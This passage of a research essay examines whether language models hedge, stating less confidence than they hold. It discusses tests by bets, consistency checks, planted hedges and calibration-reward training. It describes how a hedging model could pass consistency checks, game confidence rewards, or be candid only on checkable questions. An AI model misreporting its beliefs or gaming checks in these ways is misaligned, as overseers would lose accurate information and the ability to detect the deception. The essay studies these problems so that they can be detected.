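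The researcher should then offer several framings with the same 80% threshold. The model could choose between a flat fee of 100 and a fee of 125 payable only if the student drops out, or it could be told only that one mistake is four times as bad as the other. A hedge should push the model towards acting in every framing. If the push appears only when the choice is called a "bet", the wording is the more likely cause. Wording had a similar effect in Smolin and Wilder's study, where the weaker models set a higher threshold for bets than for equivalent decisions.

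The researcher should ask each question repeatedly, using a new conversation each time. Suppose the model's stated probability averages 60% over 20 conversations, with a standard deviation of ten points. If the answers follow a bell curve, the stated probability would exceed 80% in only about 2% of conversations, so if the model accepted the first bet in 18 of 20, noise would be a very unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the stated probability would exceed 80% in about a fifth of conversations, and the researcher would need to compare the answers more carefully. Giving the model the same written reasoning before it states a probability and before it makes the choice would remove some of this variation.

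The offers in the table cannot distinguish a hedge from a belief that rises to 85% when payoffs appear, because both lead to the same choices. In some conversations, the researcher should therefore ask for a probability after presenting the payoffs. If the model still gives 60% and takes the bet, its belief has not visibly changed, and a hedge becomes more likely. If it gives 85%, it may have changed its mind or stopped hedging. The researcher can also reverse the bet. If the model's probability of dropping out rises when it can win on that outcome and falls when it can win on the other, that probability probably depends on the payoffs.

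Finally, the researcher can multiply all the amounts by ten or replace points with dollars. If the model's choices change, the numbers or units are affecting them in a way that the formulas ignore. If the choices stay the same, the model may be calculating the best choice without the points having any value to it. Its choices would then reveal the probability it uses in that calculation, which could differ from the one it would use if it had something to lose.

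## Whether choices expose hedges, and what training does to the test

When a model states 60% confidence, a researcher can compare that figure with its bets. The model could commit itself to even less by answering 50% to every question. Those answers are useless to an overseer, but a researcher would find it very hard to catch the model in a contradiction.

### Why hedges survive consistency checks

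Consistency checks look for sets of answers that can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses them to evaluate models on questions that nobody can yet answer. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. The researchers also asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. In 10.9% of cases, the two figures added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

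Fluri and colleagues suggest that such checks could also detect dishonest answers, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But it is even easier for a model to be consistent by being vague. If it gives every claim and its negation a 50% chance each, the two always add up to 100%.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) develops ten consistency checks and measures each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. A model fails a check if this profit is at least about what the trader could guarantee against a model that gave an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

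Forecasting 50% for everything passes seven of the ten checks, though the researchers note only three of these, including the one on negation. The table shows why it fails the rest, and how a more careful hedge could pass all ten. In the table, P and Q are any two events.

| Claim | Actual belief | Always 50% | Coin tosses | Average of belief and coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
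| Q | 80% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| P and Q | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| P or Q | 95% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| Q but not P | 5% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Q, given P | 83% | 50% | 50% | 71% |

The chance of "P or Q" should equal the chance of P plus the chance of "Q but not P". If every answer is 50%, this sum is 100%, which contradicts the 50% given for "P or Q". The chance of "P and Q" should equal the chance of P times the chance of Q given P, which would be 25%, but the answer is again 50%. The remaining failure violates a version of the same rule for three events.

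A model that treats P and Q as independent coin tosses avoids these contradictions. So does a model that averages the coin-toss probabilities with its actual beliefs, even though it reports 70% for something it believes at 90%. More checks of this kind would not expose this hedge, because all the model's answers come from a single probability distribution, although not the one it believes. The hedge takes some calculation. If the model simply moved each figure halfway to 50%, its answer for "P or Q" would always be 25 percentage points below the sum of its answers for the two parts.

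An informative forecaster can easily fail the negation check. If it gives an event a 90% chance and its negation 20%, the trader's guaranteed profit is about twice the check's limit. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms, while a model that always answered 50% would have passed on all of them.

Paleka and colleagues found that the more consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, especially on checks of conditional probability. But on the negation check, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.60 for questions from forecasting platforms and −0.36 for questions generated from news articles. These correlations would not help with a model that had learned to be vague, since it could be consistent but uninformative.

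### When a bet reveals the hedge

Suppose a model says a claim is 50% likely but actually believes it is 90% likely. A researcher can ask it to back either the claim or its negation, with the same prize for being right. The hedging model should back the claim every time, whatever order the researcher lists the options in, whereas a model with no view has no reason to prefer either side.

A model that always takes one side may not be hedging, since a model with no view still has to choose and may habitually pick positive statements. The researcher can test for this by worsening the odds on the favoured side. If the model will risk four points to win one on the claim, its choices imply more than 80% confidence. A model that believed 50% would expect to lose an average of 1.5 points on that bet, so a habit of breaking ties in one direction can't explain accepting it.

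Bets reveal nothing if the model hedges in its choices as well as its words. It may pick sides at random, or treat the claim as a toss-up and refuse any bet at worse than even odds. It then speaks and chooses just as a model that knows nothing about the claim would. The researcher could still demand a plain yes or no. If the model got 90% of these questions right, it would have useful information that neither its stated confidence nor its bets expressed.

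### What would count as exposing a hedge

A gap between words and choices is good evidence of a hedge if it meets three conditions:

- The model's choices respond to the payoffs, so that it accepts some bets and refuses worse ones on the same question.
- The choices imply more confidence than the model states, whether the researcher presents them as bets, insurance, penalties or anything else.
- The choices predict the truth better than the stated confidence does.

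A model can hedge about a false claim, but if its choices predict the truth, they must draw on real information, which is what an overseer wants.

A model's choices can improve on its stated confidence in two ways. They may separate true claims from false ones that have the same stated confidence, or they may correct for a model that consistently understates its confidence. The test for information missing from a report would detect only the first, so researchers also need to check whether the stated confidence or the confidence implied by the bets is closer to how often the claims are true.

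The table applies these conditions to the main studies.

| Study | Do choices respond to payoffs? | Do they imply more confidence than stated? | Do they predict the truth beyond the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues, bets on forecasts | Mostly for coin tosses, unclear for real questions | Sometimes more, sometimes less | Not established |
| RiskEval, penalties for wrong answers | Hardly at all | Yes, at high penalties | No, on the hardest questions |
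| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Yes, in almost all models | No stated confidence to compare | Weakly related to the truth, but no report to compare |
| Barkan, Black and Sourbut, contracts | Not tested | No, if anything less | Not established |
| Yamin and colleagues, medical decisions | Not tested | Not measured | Yes, in all 16 combinations |
| Smolin and Wilder, sixteen questions | Yes, in the strongest models | No clear sign at thresholds up to 33% | Very little, in the strongest models |

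None of these studies meets all three conditions. Yamin and colleagues have the best evidence that choices contain information missing from reports. Their framework also covers agents that dislike ambiguity and plan for the worst case, so such caution can't explain the result.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* meets some of the requirements for a better test, because its models abstained more often as the threshold rose and also stated their confidence. They chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0% to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90% to 100%. A scale this coarse would hide small hedges, and it is least useful near certainty. To win one point, a model that is 90% confident should risk at most nine points and a model that is 99% confident should risk at most 99, but both would choose "Almost certain".

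Researchers could test whether a hedge that met all three conditions was also strategic by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one would be rewarded for noncommittal answers. They could then check whether the gap was larger in that copy.

### Overconfidence is the commoner finding

Many models state too much confidence and act on it. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a language model played a game with hidden information. The researchers asked what it believed about that information, recorded its moves separately, and compared both with the truth. When the model made a capture with high stated confidence, it was right in only 1 of 62 cases. Four other configurations, some using models from a second laboratory, showed weaker overconfidence. The model could still win games, so its results alone would not have revealed the problem. Its stated beliefs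 and moves agreed but were both wrong, so lower stated confidence would have been more accurate.

Models can also be underconfident without hedging. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), a language model answered a question, received advice and could then change its answer. The researchers compared its confidence with that of an ideal observer, who would give the advice its proper weight. When the advice contradicted the first answer and the model could no longer see that answer, it was far less confident in it than the ideal observer would be. If a model loses confidence in an answer and then gives it up, its choice is consistent with what it says.

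The way developers test models may help explain why overconfidence is so common. Most tests don't penalize mistakes, so a model scores best by always guessing. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, nine of ten popular evaluations give no credit for abstaining. Training for high scores on such tests encourages confident guesses.

Training on people's preferences can also discourage hedging. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Leng and colleagues that standard reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, favour answers that state high confidence. The best-documented incentives therefore push models away from hedging.

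### Planting a hedge to see whether bets find it

We don't know whether the models in the studies described so far were hedging, so we can't tell whether the tests would have detected it. Researchers could find out by instructing or training a model to understate its confidence by a known amount, then checking whether its bets match its original confidence, but none of these studies does this.

A researcher can most easily plant a hedge by telling the model never to state more than 60% confidence. But the model can see this instruction when it chooses a bet, and may apply it to bets too. A hedge planted through training is closer to one that a model has learned, and the researcher can choose exactly how much the model understates its confidence. For example, the researcher could train the model with Brier's scoring rule but replace the usual targets of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong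 one with 0.7 and 0.3. For a model with a probability p of being right, the best report would then be 0.3 + 0.4p. It would report 66% when its chance of being right was 90%, and 34% when its chance was 10%.

The researcher would then use lotteries to find the trained model's matching probability for answers with a 90% chance of being right. If the model hedges only in words, that probability should be about 90%. If it is about 66%, the hedge has spread to the model's choices. The model's reports would still vary with its chance of being right, so the information would still be there, but the bets would not have revealed it.

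The experiment would also need models without a planted hedge, to measure how often the test finds hedges that aren't there. One could be the original model, before the training, and another could be a model that states 66% and is right 66% of the time, perhaps because the researcher has withheld some of the evidence. The researcher could also plant hedges of different sizes, from five percentage points to 40, to learn how small a hedge the test can detect. The people who analyse the bets should not know which models have a planted hedge.

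Researchers could use the same models to test the method in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, which aims to establish only whether someone has misreported a belief, not what they really believe. Besides the report, the method requires one observation involving an action that affects how likely the event is. For an election forecast, the action might be a donation to one candidate's campaign. For a model's forecast of whether it will solve a programming problem, it might be an extra attempt. The method may fail if the action also changes how much the agent values the outcomes.

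A test that detects planted hedges might still miss hedges that arise in ordinary training. A hedge planted by a simple formula may affect only the numbers a model reports, whereas a general habit of avoiding commitment could affect everything the model does. Researchers could test this by rewarding one group of models for reporting low numbers and another for giving any answer that a checker can't contradict.

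### Bets that nobody can settle

Nobody can settle a bet on a question whose answer can't be checked, such as whether a long safety argument contains a hidden flaw.

Suppose a model believes a claim is 90% likely but states 60%, and is offered a bet that risks four points to win one. Accepting the bet gains it half a point on average. If the overseer settles only one such bet in a hundred and cancels the rest, the average gain falls to 0.005 points. Accepting still gains points on average whenever the model's confidence is above 80%, so a model that wanted only points should still accept. However, a reward for appearing consistent would outweigh the bet if it were worth more than 0.005 points. If the overseer never settles any bets, accepting and refusing are worth the same, and the model loses nothing by choosing as if it believed 60%.

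The chance that a bet is settled may also depend on the answer. Reviewers can sometimes find a flaw that exists, but they can rarely prove that there isn't one. Suppose they settle half of the bets when there is a flaw and a tenth when there is none. If a model thinks a flaw exists with probability p, it expects to win an even bet on the flaw with probability 0.5p and lose with probability 0.1(1 − p), so it should accept whenever p is above one sixth. A model that sincerely gave a 20% chance of a flaw would take the bet, and a researcher who assumed a threshold of 50% would conclude that it was hedging.

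Acting on a bet can prevent it from being settled. Fluri and colleagues point out that a prediction can influence the predicted outcome, and that people may not follow a model's recommendation if they detect a problem with it. If a model bets that a plan will fail and the overseer abandons the plan, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

One partial solution is to mix questions that nobody can check with similar ones that the overseer can check, and settle only the bets on the checkable ones. The model then has a reason to bet carefully on every question, if it can't tell the two kinds apart. The overseer can also raise the payoffs to make up for settling fewer bets, although larger stakes make some models more cautious. Bets on forecasts are easier to settle, because the outcomes eventually become known. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts about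 events up to 2028, and researchers could later compare those forecasts, and any bets on the same events, with what happened.

It is unclear how much current models' bets depend on whether anyone will settle them. Todasco settled his models' wagers in imaginary coins, and he suggests that the instruction to maximise coins, along with a running scoreboard, directed the models' attention to the link between risk and payoff. A bet on a question that nobody can check has no such scoreboard. Researchers could offer the same bets under two conditions, telling the model in one that they will check the answer that evening and in the other that nobody ever will. If a model acted on higher confidence only when told of a check, an overseer could learn little from its bets on uncheckable questions.

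### Training with payoffs that depend on the truth

Points in a prompt have no effect after the conversation ends, but rewards in training change the model. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score depends on both the stated confidence and the right answer, the model has a lasting incentive to state its confidence accurately.

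Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe their training method as a betting game in which the model's stated confidence is the size of its bet. After answering a question, the model rates its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability, s. The reward is based on log(s) if the answer is right and log(1 − s) if it is wrong, so hedging and overclaiming both lower the average reward. For example, before the researchers rescale the rewards, a model with an 80% chance of being right gets an average of −0.50 if it says 80%, −0.59 if it says 60% and −0.64 if it says 95%.

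A model trained on this reward alone could earn the maximum, log(1) = 0, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by having the model answer first and then training only the confidence it states. Their main model's accuracy stayed at 63%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model's answers and stated confidence together. The reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives its confidence as s, the expected reward is p² − (p − s)². This is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and gives p as its confidence. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.81 if the stated confidence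 is 90% and 0.72 if it is 60%.

The squared penalty matters here because it is bounded. If the reward were instead one point for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

The table shows the calibration errors. The baseline for *Rewarding Doubt*, which trained Llama 3 8B, is the same model before training. The baseline for *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5 7B, is a copy rewarded only for correct answers.

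| Training | Test | Comparison model | With the confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trained on TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 |
| | MedQA (medical questions) | 0.448 | 0.115 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Three mathematics tests | 0.26 | 0.10 |

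Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on the six other tests, where the calibration error was 0.40 before any training. Asking the model trained this way to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, reducing its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The confidence reward also made the model's confidence more consistent across answers. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%. On other tests, the total was often higher, so the model was still too confident in answers that contradicted one another.

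These experiments show that a model can have useful information about its confidence without stating it. Before the training in *Rewarding Doubt*, the model stated higher confidence in a correct TriviaQA answer than in a wrong one about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. On the same measure, a separate classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 82%, and the model's own reports scored 86% after training. The original model was overconfident rather than hedging, since it mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10.

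The same rewards should raise the stated confidence of a model that hedges, since they penalise understating confidence as well as overstating it. But the researchers started with overconfident models, so their results don't show how well this works. The incentive to correct small hedges is also weak. Under the squared penalty, understating confidence by ten percentage points lowers the score by only 0.01 points on average. Suppose another part of the training gives a bonus for modesty, which rises steadily from zero for stating 100% to 0.2 points for stating 0%. The model would then score highest by understating its confidence by ten percentage points.

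Training of this kind also requires questions with known correct answers. The CommonsenseQA result shows that better calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. A model might also learn to be candid on the kinds of questions developers can check and remain vague on the rest.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes scoring a model's decision to answer, without asking it for a number. Each question in an evaluation would state a confidence target, t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, so answering would be worthwhile only if the model's confidence were above t. The paper's example pairs a 75% target with a two-point penalty, but its formula gives three points. A two-point penalty would set the threshold at 67%.

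The paper recommends adding these targets to the evaluations that developers already use, because a few specialised tests would have little influence while the main ones continued to reward guessing. It reports no training experiment. An evaluator could also raise t and check whether a model answers more selectively. But the score would depend only on whether the model answered and whether it was right. A model that answered as if it were 90% confident could still say 60% when asked, without affecting its score.

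### Training choices to match words

Developers can also make a model's words and choices agree without using the right answers. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* trains each model to choose the action that its own stated belief implies. In the paper's words, its measures "certify coherence rather than accuracy".

Training that treats a model's stated confidence as correct could make matters worse if the model hedges. Suppose a model states 60% for claims it believes at 90%, and accepts bets on them that risk four points to win one. The training would teach it to refuse these bets. Its words and choices would then agree, but its reports would be no more honest, and it would give up an average of half a point per refusal. The overseer would also lose the evidence of hedging.

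Making a model's answers agree with one another is no safer. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better. Always answering 50%, for example, would pass many of them.

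Developers who train a model for coherence between its stated confidence and its choices should keep some kinds of bets out of the training and use questions with known answers to compare the model's behaviour on those bets before and after. If the model becomes less willing to bet while its stated confidence and accuracy stay the same, the training has made its choices as cautious as its statements. If its stated confidence rises towards its accuracy and it keeps taking the same bets, the training has reduced its hedging.
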